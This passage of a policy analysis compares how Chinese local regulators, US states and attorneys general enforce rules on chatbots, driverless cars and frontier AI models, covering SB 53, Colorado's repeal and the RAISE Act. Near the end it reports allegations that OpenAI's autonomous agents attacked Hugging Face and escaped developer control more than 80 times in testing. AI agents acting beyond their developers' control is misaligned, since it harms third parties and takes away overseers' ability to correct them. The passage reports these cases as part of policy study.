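Officials who want promotion must also keep their territory politically stable. A chatbot that criticises the Party can embarrass them immediately, while a fault in a chemical plant's control software may go unnoticed for years. Officials therefore probably enforce content rules firmly, even against companies that bring growth, and pay less attention to other safety rules.

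The best-documented cases look like this:

| Case | Violation | Who started it |
|---|---|---|
| Tencent and Ant Group told not to offer ChatGPT, early 2023 | Access to an unapproved foreign chatbot | National authorities |
| Apple removes over 100 chatbot apps from its Chinese store, 2023 | Unapproved chatbots | National authorities |
| Platforms in Shanghai remove content and disable agents, 2025 | Illegal or misleading content | National campaign, which the city regulator carried out |
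| Founder of the companion app Alien Chat prosecuted | AI-generated pornography | Prosecutors |
| Wider enforcement of labelling rules, 2026 | Missing or inadequate labels | National regulator |
| ByteDance warned | Missing or inadequate labels | Unclear |

All of these cases involve content, labels or permission to offer a chatbot. In none of them did the authorities punish a company for an unreliable model, a skipped ethics review or a system that a person could not override. This was also the pattern in April 2018, when Chinese app stores temporarily removed Toutiao, ByteDance's news app, for spreading inappropriate material. ByteDance blamed its recommendation algorithm, and the authorities required more human oversight to bring the content into line with socialist values.

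The pattern supports the stability explanation, but the timing of the rules provides a simpler one. The content rules for generative AI have applied since 2023 and the labelling standard since 2025, while the ethics measures are only eight months old. Authorities could not have punished a company in 2024 for skipping a review that was introduced in 2026. Capacity may also matter, because internet regulators have long experience of policing online content, whereas many provinces are only now finding people who can judge whether an autonomous system is safe. Comparisons between enforcement of the content rules and of other safety rules should therefore start in April 2026 at the earliest, and preferably after the provinces have had time to appoint experts.

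Content enforcement also does little harm to the local economy. If a platform in Shanghai deletes 820,000 posts, it keeps its staff, its users and most of its revenue, so even an official who cares only about growth could agree to the deletions. They do not show that officials value stability more than growth, because officials did not have to choose between the two. Suspending the city's most profitable chatbot over political content would be much better evidence.

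Officials may also favour content enforcement partly because its results are easier to measure. A regulator can report the number of deleted posts and closed accounts to Beijing within weeks, so officials would prefer this work even if their superiors cared equally about other safety rules. This explanation and the stability explanation predict different behaviour once Beijing starts to count ethics reviews. If measurement is the main obstacle, officials will complete many more reviews, though perhaps superficial ones. If they act mainly out of fear of political trouble, they will continue to neglect reviews of products that pose no political risk.

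### What the cases cannot settle

The table probably overstates Beijing's share. National campaigns and actions against famous companies get attention from lawyers and foreign reporters, while a city regulator's summons to a small company may appear only in a local notice. Some warnings never become public, so a province with no published cases is not necessarily lax.

It is also hard to tell whether a case started with the city regulator or with Beijing. A regulator that acts during a national campaign may have been waiting for permission to deal with a problem it already knew about, or it may have ignored the problem until Beijing asked for results. The number of deleted posts would be the same either way. Dates would help, because a regulator that opened its investigation before the campaign was probably willing to act without pressure. It would also help to compare how strictly the same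 regulator enforced the same rule before and after the campaign.

The cases are also not a representative sample of companies. The CAC pays particular attention to services with many users, so it would find more violations at large companies even if small ones broke the rules just as often. This makes it hard to tell whether local authorities protect their largest employers. Answering that would require data on how often the authorities inspected each company and what they found, including inspections that led to no penalty.

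The filing system could provide better evidence than the published cases. It handles applications from many provinces under one set of national rules, and the CAC sees what each local regulator has passed on. If the CAC retested a random sample of filed models, it could check whether regulators in provinces with ambitious AI growth targets had missed more problems than others. It could do the same with locally registered apps, where the local regulator has more control. A higher failure rate among companies that received local subsidies would point to favouritism, especially if the same officials had found similar faults in companies without subsidies.

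## What do driverless cars show about local licensing?

States and cities have licensed driverless cars for longer than any other AI product. California adopted its first testing rules in September 2014, almost nine years before China required chatbot providers to file with regulators. The results of licensing are also easier to see with cars, because when a car fails, it blocks a road or hurts somebody, and the police respond.

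| | Wuhan | Arizona | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who let the cars onto the road | City authorities | Governor, by executive order | Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) and the state utilities commission |
| What they stood to gain | Probably credit for investment and technology | Jobs, and votes for the governor | Jobs and taxes for the state, but little for the DMV itself |
| Earlier warnings | Stalled driverless cars in San Francisco, three months before | 37 crashes and incidents, about which the state never asked | A collision with a fire truck (2023); cars in construction zones (May 2026) |
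| What went wrong | 100 to 200 taxis stopped in traffic, March 2026 | A test car killed a pedestrian, March 2018 | A taxi dragged a pedestrian, October 2023; taxis entered a closed construction area, November 2026 |
| Who stepped in | City authorities and national ministries | Governor | DMV |

### Wuhan

On the evening of 31 March 2026, driverless taxis from Baidu's Apollo Go service stopped in the middle of roads across Wuhan. Police began receiving calls at 8:57 p.m., according to Caixin's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026) cites a traffic officer's estimate of at least 100 cars, while Carscoops (2026) reports up to 200. Other drivers ran into some of the stopped cars, and one passenger took half an hour to reach a customer representative, but nobody reported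 an injury.

The police blamed a system failure. An unnamed source quoted by Carscoops said Baidu's engineers had ordered the cars to stop and collect data. By early September, Apollo Go had not published the cause, according to the Chinese outlet FintecDaily.

China's national government has mostly let local governments decide how to introduce driverless taxis, so the rules differ from city to city. Wuhan became Apollo Go's largest fully driverless zone, covering 3,000 square kilometres. Cheng and Lim had already cited the city as a place where local authorities applied rules selectively to attract an AI company. A project of that size presumably helps a city leader's record, but this is inferred from how superiors generally score officials, because the permits contain no evidence of motive.

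Wuhan had some warning. In December 2025 a power cut in San Francisco knocked out traffic lights and left cars from Waymo, a sister company of Google, stopped in the road. Wuhan's officials may have lacked the skill to find a fault that can stop a whole fleet, since a road test of a single car would not reveal it. But they needed no technical skill to ask how many people would answer the phones if a hundred cars stopped at once, or how quickly the company could move them.

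Apollo Go stopped taking passengers anywhere in Wuhan the next day, and the city's transport bureau promised to publish the results of an investigation. Three national ministries and the Cyberspace Administration met eight of the largest driverless-car companies and told them to inspect themselves. Reuters reports that the central authorities also ordered local governments to carry out self-inspections and supervise road tests more strictly. Self-inspection is a weak check on a local enforcer, because the officials who granted the permits have to look for their own mistakes.

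Bloomberg's *China Suspends Autonomous Driving Permits After Baidu Outage* (2026) then reported a national freeze on new licences. Companies could keep their existing services but not add cars, start pilot projects or enter new cities. Reuters could not confirm the freeze at the time. By July some cities were issuing permits again, and the software company Momenta received one of the first in Shenzhen, according to AutoTechInsight's *Mainland China resumes issuing robo-taxi permits after safety review*. Apollo Go returned to Wuhan in August, but only in three districts, mostly on roads away from the busy centre.

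The four-month shutdown suggests that Wuhan cared about more than growth, but it is weak evidence of what the city would have done if left alone. Beijing was watching, and an official who restarted the taxis in May would have taken a large personal risk.

The freeze also affected every city, whether or not it had supervised its fleet well. Pony.ai's taxis were running normally in four cities, yet the company could not expand there. If a careful city loses new permits along with a careless one, it has less reason to be careful. A freeze limited to Wuhan, or to cities that could not show how they had checked their fleets, would have rewarded good supervision.

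### Arizona

In August 2015 Governor Doug Ducey signed an executive order that allowed companies to test driverless cars on Arizona's public roads, with or without a person inside, as long as someone could direct the car if necessary. The order required state agencies to support the testing, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Support for Autonomous Vehicle (AV) Testing and Operation*. It did not require the state's transportation department to ask companies for applications, according to the National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

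Arizona was open about its motives. The order also created an oversight committee. The Arizona Department of Transportation's *Arizona Self-Driving Vehicle Oversight Committee*, which announced the members, linked the committee to the governor's mission of boosting growth and creating jobs. An official from the governor's office chaired it. According to ABC15's *Governor's Office* (2018), the committee met twice. One meeting lasted 42 minutes, and the committee kept no written minutes of the other. The governor's office replied that the committee's purpose was to advise on how to advance testing, which it had done, and that the governor took safety advice from state departments.

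Phoenix New Times wrote that success with driverless cars could help Governor Ducey's political career as well as Arizona's economy.

Competition with California made the policy more visible. In December 2016 Uber put self-driving cars on San Francisco's streets without a permit, arguing that a car with an operator in the driver's seat was not autonomous under state law. A video showed one of the cars going through a red light. On 21 December California's DMV revoked the registrations of 16 cars, the San Francisco broadcaster KQED reported. Uber had already warned that it might move the cars somewhere friendlier.

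One day later, the Arizona Department of Transportation's *Statement on Uber relocating self-driving vehicle testing to Arizona* (2016) advertised that the state required no special permits or licences. Ducey welcomed Uber with "open arms and wide open roads", in a statement quoted by The Drive.

Uber was in Arizona before its dispute with California, so strict enforcement in California did not push it there. CBS News' *Emails reveal Uber's cozy relationship with Arizona governor* dates Uber's first tests on Arizona's public roads to August 2016, four months before the dispute. The emails also show the governor's staff setting up meetings for Uber and promoting its food-delivery service on request. The governor's office denied that the early tests had been secret, and defended its help for Uber by pointing to the thousands of jobs coming to the state.

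Uber's test vehicles had 37 crashes and incidents while driving themselves between September 2016 and March 2018, according to IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude*. Most were minor, but in one, an operator who grabbed the wheel to avoid a head-on collision hit a parked vehicle. Arizona officials told federal investigators they had collected no safety information from the companies. A committee representative said its members thought many other states' laws stifled innovation without making anyone much safer.

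On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe. The car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object, and never predicted her path. Uber had switched off the manufacturer's automatic braking and relied on the operator, who was looking at a phone. Five months before the crash, the company had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one.

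The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause. It listed contributing factors that included Uber's poor safety culture, Herzberg's crossing away from a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and the state transportation department's "insufficient oversight". It described the state's lack of an application process as a shortcoming.

Eight days after the crash, Ducey suspended Uber's tests. Korosec (2018) noted that this was unusual for a governor who had promoted light regulation to attract companies and well-paid technology jobs. But the rules stayed the same, and in November 2019 the NTSB found that any other developer could still test cars in Arizona the same way Uber had. Even for cars with nobody inside, companies only had to send the state a written statement within 60 days of starting, and the state had no process for checking it.

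Arizona's inspectors had hardly any rules to apply, so they did not overlook a violation. The desire for growth had already shaped the rules, which was easy because the same governor courted the companies and wrote the order. An investigator who compared only how strictly states enforced their own rules would find nothing wrong with Arizona.

Pennsylvania is a useful comparison because Uber had also been testing in Pittsburgh, and the state had no testing guidance before the crash either. It published guidance about four months later, and officials told the NTSB that Herzberg's death had strongly influenced it. A company that tests above 25 miles per hour now needs either a second operator in the front of the car or extra training for a single operator. The Uber car in Tempe was travelling at 45 miles per hour with one operator. Although applications are voluntary, all six companies testing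 in Pennsylvania applied, and officials asked each for more information before approving it. At least in this industry, those requests did not drive all the companies out of the state.

### California

California's legislature told the DMV to write rules for driverless cars. A company needs one permit to test with an operator, another to test without one, and a third to offer cars for public use. It also has to train its operators and report crashes. By January 2019 the DMV had approved 62 permits for testing with an operator, so Uber's departure had not led to a mass departure of other companies.

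Companies must also report every year how often the software or the operator ended automated driving. The NTSB mentions a criticism of this rule that fits the multitask problem. A developer can improve its figures, but make the road more dangerous, by letting the software keep driving when it should hand over control.

The DMV was stricter with Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. After a Cruise taxi collided with a fire truck with its siren on, the DMV asked the company to halve its fleet, according to InsideEVs. On 2 October 2023, another Cruise taxi hit a pedestrian in San Francisco, stopped, then tried to pull over with the pedestrian underneath, moving about 20 feet. Cruise did not disclose this second movement when it met officials the next day. The DMV learned of it from another government agency, The Drive reports, and suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October (California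 DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023)).

The DMV had relied on the company's account, and a supervisor that is willing to act may still look lenient if it can be misled. In this case, a second agency with its own information solved the problem. A company has fewer people to convince in a Chinese province where one department both promotes the industry and organises the reviews.

California's agencies differed in strictness. The utilities commission shares authority over driverless cars with the DMV, and San Francisco had asked it to impose safety requirements before allowing more of them. According to San Francisco's *City Attorney statement on DMV suspension of Cruise autonomous vehicles* (2023), the city was still urging the commission to reverse an unlimited expansion when the DMV suspended Cruise. San Francisco, the most local of the three authorities, wanted the strictest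 rules. This fits the theory of spillovers, since the city bore the harm from blocked fire engines and injured pedestrians, while the benefits of a new industry spread across the state.

On 11 November 2026 the DMV barred driverless cars run by Waymo, by then the leading American operator, from all freeways in California, calling the cars an "imminent hazard", according to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). On 5 November three Waymo cars had driven into an active construction closure on a freeway south of San Francisco, and a day later another had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were slowing traffic. Waymo said the construction incidents had caused no collisions or injuries. Its cars still run on ordinary streets, and it can return to the freeways once it shows the DMV that it has fixed the problem.

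The DMV was stricter here than Arizona had been, because it acted before anybody was hurt. But Waymo's cars had already driven into construction zones on 18 May. The DMV says in KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’: California DMV Restricts Waymo Freeway Operations* (2026) that the new incidents followed earlier restrictions and corrective measures. Those measures evidently failed, and a less favorable reading is that the DMV let the cars continue before it had good evidence that the measures would work.

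Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* reports that the order applied only in California, but Waymo stopped its freeway rides everywhere, including in Phoenix. A strict state can therefore protect people in a lenient one, as long as the company uses much the same software in both. The lenient state then has even less reason to pay for its own inspectors.

### What strictness costs

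Keeping a safe car off the road also leads to injuries. *Fortune* reported in November 2026 that Waymo had analysed more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026 and found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. At that rate, if human drivers would have 100 injury crashes in a year of driving, Waymo's cars would have 18 over the same distance. A regulator's decision to delay the cars for that year would therefore lead to 82 more injury crashes, provided that the passengers would otherwise have travelled in ordinary cars rather than by bus or not at all.

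These figures come from the company itself, and they are weak evidence in the dispute over freeways. Waymo has offered the public freeway rides only since November 2025, so most of the miles come from ordinary streets, and a low average is compatible with a serious danger to road workers. The figures also don't excuse Arizona's treatment of Uber, whose software in 2018 was far less mature. They are a good reason to keep restrictions as narrow as the DMV's, which did not affect Waymo's city service.

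California's permit rules do not seem to have delayed Waymo much, which weakens the argument Arizona's defenders could make that its light rules helped to produce today's safer cars. Waymo did test in the Phoenix suburbs for years, and Korosec credits Arizona's policy with making the area a prime destination for the industry. But in early 2019 Waymo was also the only company with a Californian permit to test without an operator, and in 2025 it extended its public service to freeways around San Francisco and Los Angeles as well as Phoenix. A small company without Waymo's money might be delayed more.

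It is unclear whether stricter licensing makes testing safer. The NTSB recommended it, but acknowledged in 2019 that no comprehensive study had measured how state rules affect safety.

### Why was California stricter?

California differs mainly in that it required permits beforehand and sometimes acted before anyone was injured. It was not quicker to punish. Its DMV took three weeks to suspend Cruise, while Apollo Go's taxis in Wuhan were out of service within a day and Uber's tests in Arizona stopped within eight days.

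One possible reason is that the DMV is not responsible for attracting investment. Holmstrom and Milgrom's advice to separate tasks that are easy to measure from those that are hard to measure would favour such an agency over a committee run from a governor's office. But the DMV was not hostile to the industry. On the day it revoked Uber's registrations, its director promised to speed up the company's permit application. The utilities commission, which is not an investment agency either, allowed the expansion that San Francisco opposed. Separating a regulator from investment promotion may therefore make strict enforcement possible, but it does not guarantee it.

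California also risked little by being strict, because it already had the industry, including the headquarters of Uber, Cruise and Waymo. Losing 16 cars made little difference to it, whereas Arizona was trying to build an industry. A company can move its test cars to another state, but a taxi service that leaves San Francisco loses its passengers there. If fear of losing companies were decisive, the DMV should therefore have been gentler with Uber's tests in 2016 than with Waymo's taxis in 2026, but it was strict with both. This suggests that California did not feel much threatened, though a state with less to offer might behave differently.

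Public pressure probably explains some of the timing. Videos of the red light in 2016 and the highway patrol in 2026 spread widely, and San Francisco's mayor and cyclists criticised Uber. But Wuhan's stranded passengers also posted videos, and the footage of Herzberg's death, which Ducey called disturbing, led to a suspension but no change in Arizona's rules. Outrage seems to be enough to stop one company for a while, but it does less to produce a permit system. California had created its permit system before any of these incidents.

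That system may matter more than the attitudes of the officials who run it. The DMV had permits it could suspend and crash reports it could read. Arizona's transportation department had neither, so even a determined official there would have learned of the 37 incidents only by asking Uber to disclose them voluntarily. California's apparent greater willingness to act is partly the result of a stronger rule and better information.

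Three cases are too few to separate these explanations, especially since California differs from Arizona and Wuhan in all of these respects. Something also went wrong in all three cases, so they leave out any city that quietly refused a dangerous fleet and any careless city that was lucky. Lenient states are especially hard to judge because those that do not collect crash reports leave little evidence of what they missed.

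Waymo now operates in 15 American metropolitan areas, which allows a better test. Its cars and software are much the same everywhere, but states differ in their rules and in how much they hope to attract the industry. Researchers could compare how each state responded to similar incidents, including those in which nobody was hurt and no video spread. They would need incident records from the company or the federal government, since the most lenient states may not have any.

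## Do US states go easy on the AI firms they want to attract?

In Arizona, the governor who courted the driverless-car companies also wrote the rules for them. For chatbots and frontier models, state legislatures write the laws, governors sign or veto them, and attorneys general take companies to court. Governors in California, Colorado and New York have pushed for weaker AI laws than their legislatures first passed. Attorneys general have been tougher, and in November 2026 California's attorney general sued OpenAI, which is based in San Francisco. But they have relied on older laws, mostly about consumer protection, and no state seems to have penalised a company yet under a law written for AI safety.

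### Three officials with different rewards

A governor usually leads the state's efforts to recruit employers, and can claim credit on the day a company announces new jobs. A weak safety law may do no visible harm until the governor has left office. Companies that dislike a bill also need to persuade only the governor to veto it.

Most legislators represent districts without an AI company, so they gain little if one stays in the state. Sponsoring a prominent law, however, can make them well known. One exception is Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both of California's frontier AI bills, who represents San Francisco, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based.

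Voters elect the attorney general in 43 states, so in most states the governor cannot dismiss the person who enforces the law. Attorneys general do not recruit companies, and a successful case brings them publicity and sometimes a large settlement. Many later run for governor and may not want a reputation for driving employers away, but suing a company from another state carries little risk of that. If these incentives matter, governors are likely to soften the rules and attorneys general are likely to enforce them firmly, especially against companies from other states.

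### California's two bills

Wiener's first bill, SB 1047, passed the legislature in August 2024. It covered models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and over $100 million to train. It would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties or a cyberattack causing $500 million in damage.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 that September. In his veto message, he mainly criticised the bill's design. He thought that singling out the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill set the same strict standards whether or not anyone used the model in a risky setting.

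Newsom also began his message by pointing out that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, a figure repeated in Regulatory Oversight's *California Charts the Frontier With First Law Setting Reporting and Compliance Requirements* (2025). OpenAI had warned Wiener in a letter that the bill would drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of the state. Eight of California's members of Congress also intervened (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Wiener replied that a company could not escape the bill by moving, because it applied to anyone doing business in California. This was a good answer to the threat of relocation, but it did not address the possibility that a developer might withhold a model from Californians.

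After the veto, Newsom convened a working group of experts. Senator Scott Wiener's office presented the second bill, SB 53, as applying the group's advice to "trust, but verify" (*Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*). Newsom signed it in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (in force) |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models | No release if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | No ban, but the developer must publish a safety framework and follow it |
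| Shutdown | Developer must be able to shut the model down | No such duty |
| Outside audit | Every year | Framework must describe how the developer uses outside assessors |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
| Highest penalty | If a violation caused harm, 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, or 30% for a repeat | $1 million per violation |

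The first penalty under SB 1047 could have reached $10 million for a model trained with $100 million of computing power, ten times the maximum for a violation of SB 53. The new law protects employees who report dangers. It also promotes the industry through a plan for a public computing cluster, CalCompute, which would give start-ups and researchers cheaper access to computing power.

The evidence is mixed on whether Newsom gave up safety to keep companies. Wilson Sonsini's *California Enacts Major AI Safety Legislation for Frontier AI Developers* (2025) calls SB 53 a "pared-back successor" to SB 1047, which failed amid industry opposition. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, attributes the weakening to lobbying by technology companies. But the industry was divided. Elon Musk, who owns the AI company xAI, supported SB 1047, and Anthropic endorsed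 SB 53. Newsom's objections to SB 1047's design were also reasonable, although SB 53 does not address them very well. It uses the same computing threshold and adds one for revenue, so it too leaves out small, specialised models. SB 53 reduced the cost to developers much more than it reduced the focus on large models, which suggests that cost mattered more to Newsom than his veto message implied.

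### Colorado's repeal

Colorado's law, SB 24-205 of May 2024, addressed discrimination by "high-risk" AI systems, those that help decide who gets a job, a loan, a home or medical treatment. Governor Jared Polis signed it but complained the same day that it created a "complex compliance regime", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*. He soon set up a working group to revise it.

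Colorado's legislature was slow to amend the law. According to *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) by EPIC, a privacy organisation that opposed the repeal, amendments failed in the regular session of 2025 and again in a special session that Polis had called partly to pass them. Legislators only postponed the law's effective date from February to June 2026.

In April 2026 xAI asked a federal court to block Colorado's AI law, arguing that it violated constitutional rights to free speech and equal protection. The US Justice Department moved to join the case. Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, agreed with xAI to hold off enforcement. The court then barred Weiser from even investigating violations that occurred before it ruled on xAI's request or in the two weeks after. The order also covered any replacement law from the same legislative session.

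Within weeks the legislature passed a replacement, SB 26-189, by a large majority, and Polis signed it on 14 May. The lists in EPIC's account and in a comparison by the law firm Lowenstein Sandler show that it dropped:

- the duty of developers, and of companies using their systems, to take care to avoid discrimination
- risk management programmes at companies that use the systems
- impact assessments, at first use and every year afterwards
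- developers' reports to the attorney general on discrimination risks they discover
- developers' public inventories of their systems

From January 2027 companies will instead have to tell people when an automated tool materially influences an important decision about them. Anyone who gets a bad result can ask for an explanation, correct wrong data and request a human review where that is commercially reasonable. The attorney general must usually give a company 60 days to fix a violation before suing, if it can be fixed. An official can check compliance with most of these duties by looking for a notice. The legislature removed the duties that made companies find out whether their systems discriminated.

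In his statement on signing the first law, Governor Polis expressed concern about its effect on an industry that was driving technological progress in the state. His enthusiastic remark at the second signing about lowering the cost of doing business is poor evidence about AI, because CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026) shows that he was talking about a different law, on reviewing state rules every five years.

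Polis also supported the failed ten-year federal moratorium on state AI laws, which Weiser and about 40 other attorneys general opposed. His support suggests that he feared Colorado would have stricter rules than every other state, not that he hoped to attract companies with the lightest rules, because a moratorium would have made all states equally lenient.

Governor Polis had asked for changes almost two years before the lawsuit, so it cannot explain why he wanted them, but it may explain why the legislature finally agreed and what it took out. Bloomberg Law's *Overhaul of Colorado AI Bias Law Headed to Polis for Signature* (2026) notes that the new text left out both the bias audits and the diversity provision that the Justice Department had challenged. The approaching June deadline would have put pressure on legislators even without the lawsuit.

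People outside the governor's office also had doubts about the design. Robert Rodriguez, the Senate majority leader who sponsored both laws, called the first one "pretty aggressive" and admitted he had perhaps been a little ahead of the times. Weiser had joined Polis and Rodriguez in a 2024 letter promising revisions. Concern for the industry probably started the retreat, and the lawsuit and the deadline helped complete it. Nobody can say how much of the original law would have survived without xAI.

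The first law never took effect, so Weiser's lack of cases under it is not evidence of leniency. xAI is not a Colorado company, and it threatened the state with defeat in court rather than the loss of jobs. A company can weaken a state's rules by suing even if it has no operations there to move. xAI had already sued California in December 2025 over a law that makes companies disclose their training data, according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025).

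### Do states undercut each other?

If states were racing to the bottom, New York should have offered AI companies lighter rules than California. Governor Kathy Hochul did cut back the state's bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. The legislature's June 2025 version allowed fines of up to $10 million, and $30 million for repeat violations. Hochul signed the bill that December only after legislators agreed to bring it closer to California's SB 53, and the limits are now $1 million and $3 million.

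However, New York went no lower than California's level. Its fines for repeat violations are higher, and its usual deadline for reporting a critical safety incident, 72 hours, is much shorter. Illinois has passed a similar law that takes effect in 2027. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) finds that all three laws are built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Hochul seems to have treated California's law as a ceiling in 2025, but it also seems to have been a model for states that might otherwise have done nothing.

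An older study, *Regulatory Competition and Environmental Enforcement* (Konisky 2007), found a similar pattern in how states enforced three federal pollution laws, on air, water and hazardous waste, between 1985 and 2000. In a race to the bottom, a state that inspects 60% of its factories each year should cut its inspections if a rival drops from 50% to 40%, because its disadvantage has grown. A state that is already laxer than its rival has no such reason to react.

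Konisky found that states adjusted their enforcement of pollution laws in response to the states they competed with, even when they were already at an advantage, and that rivals could pull enforcement up as well as down. This is evidence against a general race to the bottom, but not against competition itself. Neighbouring states may also have moved together partly because a recession or pressure from the same federal office affected them all. The federal government could step in when a state neglected those laws, but no federal AI safety law gives it that role today, so states may have more room to be lax about AI.

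By autumn 2026 New York was moving towards stricter rules. StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026) describes a proposal for independent audits by state-licensed auditors and possible limits on the computing power that AI companies use. *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (Spangler, 2026) reports Hochul saying that the state could also require safeguards such as a "kill switch". The governor's office still has the same interest in investment, so a governor's wish for growth does not permanently determine the governor's position on AI safety.

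### The attorneys general go to court

The main state actions against AI developers in 2026 look like this:

| Action | Main legal basis | Is the company based there? |
|---|---|---|
| California orders xAI to stop producing sexual deepfakes, January | Laws on sexual images and unfair competition | Yes, at the time |
| Florida sues OpenAI, June | Consumer protection | No |
| Eight states sue OpenAI, October | Consumer protection, with privacy law and negligence in some states | No |
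| California sues OpenAI, November | Unfair competition and public nuisance | Yes |

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened the xAI investigation after users of its chatbot, Grok, had posted large numbers of sexual images of real people, including children, online. Two days later he sent the company a cease-and-desist letter. xAI's head office was in Palo Alto at the time. The harm was visible and outrageous, and no official could expect to lose votes by opposing it, so the case is weak evidence of how the state would treat a local company over a hidden defect.

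Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed the eight suits of 14 October. They accuse OpenAI of marketing ChatGPT as safe while it encouraged suicide and violence, fed delusions and gave dangerous medical advice. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) found large identical passages in the complaints, and the states have the same lawyers. But they filed separately because they want local juries to decide the cases, according to *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026).

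The suits go beyond chatbots to cite the July attack on Hugging Face. Iowa added a separate count about OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents, and Arizona alleges that the company deceived consumers by failing to secure its test environments. The states want penalties and also court orders that could stop advanced testing until OpenAI has specific safeguards. If a judge granted those orders, a consumer protection statute would restrict frontier research more than SB 53 does.

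None of the eight states acting against OpenAI is home to its headquarters. Their residents use ChatGPT, but most of the jobs at stake are in California, so the theory of spillovers roughly predicts their action. Arizona is one of the eight, although its governor once imposed almost no requirements on Uber. The current action comes a decade later from a different official, and OpenAI has less to offer the state than Uber did.

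Attorneys general had other reasons to sue. The same approach had just won $942 million from Meta, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). Six of the eight states were about to elect an attorney general, but that is only slightly above the national share, about thirty states out of fifty. Seven of the eight attorneys general are Republicans, as were all fifteen in a coalition that had demanded answers from OpenAI in August. In 2023, 42 attorneys general from both parties sued Meta. Most states have not sued OpenAI, and it is unclear whether they think the cases are weak, lack the lawyers to bring them or prefer to stay on good terms with the industry.

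California's suit of 16 November is better evidence, because the state has more to lose. *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, from the California Attorney General's Office, alleges that hundreds of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days, and that OpenAI learned of the attack from Hugging Face. OpenAI has also told the state that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Attorney General Bonta wants a court to order changes to how the company works and take away any profits from the practices in question. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified, and that it has published technical reports and strengthened its safeguards.

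Bonta had been friendlier a year earlier. In September 2025, Bonta felt "encouraged" after a talk with OpenAI's chief executive about child safety (Insurance Journal, 2025). A month later, Bonta allowed the company to restructure in return for binding commitments on safety and security. The attorney general's announcement also listed OpenAI's promise to remain in California as a concession, so even an official who does not recruit companies may want to keep them.

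That interest did not prevent the suit. Bonta opened a formal investigation in August 2026, served a subpoena at the end of September and sued less than four months after OpenAI disclosed the attack. By then, doing nothing would also have embarrassed him, because other states were already demanding answers about a company in his jurisdiction. He sued thirteen days after the November election, so the suit can hardly have been a bid for votes that month.

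### The AI safety laws themselves

SB 53 did not cover the Hugging Face attack. State officials said the attack fell below the law's reporting threshold, as Pho recounts, and Wiener argued that Newsom should have signed the first bill. Kumayama and colleagues explain that a loss of control over a model counts as a critical incident only if it causes death or injury. A model that deceives its developer can also count, but only if the deception increases the risk of a catastrophe, which the law defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. An official could have stretched the deception category to fit the attack. But Bonta went on to sue, so a weak rule explains the officials' decision better than reluctance to confront OpenAI does.

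Bonta's complaint shows the consequences. It accuses OpenAI of answering subpoenas with blog posts, public information and redacted messages. If the law had required reports on all serious losses of control, the state would not have had to extract a list of more than 80 incidents from an unwilling company. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) recommends that California ensure it gets enough information on serious incidents and strengthen its capacity to evaluate models.

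California does not appear to have publicly penalized or sued anyone under SB 53 as of early December 2026, though at least one company has been accused of violating it. In February the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released a coding model without the safeguards its own framework promised, which OpenAI denied. SB 53 was written for this sort of dispute, but it had been in force for only a few weeks at the time, and the state may still be investigating.

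The older laws may also be more useful in court. Smalley (2026), in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, reports that Bonta is seeking $2,500 per violation from each defendant. A single breach of SB 53 can cost $1 million, as much as 400 of these violations, but a court might count a separate violation for every customer misled by a false statement. SB 53 can help with such cases even when nobody enforces it directly, because it requires companies to publish their safety promises. An attorney general can then compare those promises with what a company did and sue for deception.

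The RAISE Act does not take effect until January 2027, so New York has no enforcement record to judge. Its Department of Financial Services, part of the governor's administration, has a new Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT) to register large developers and receive incident reports. DIGIT opened its registration portal on 10 November. A week later Attorney General Letitia James announced a separate unit to take violators to court, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

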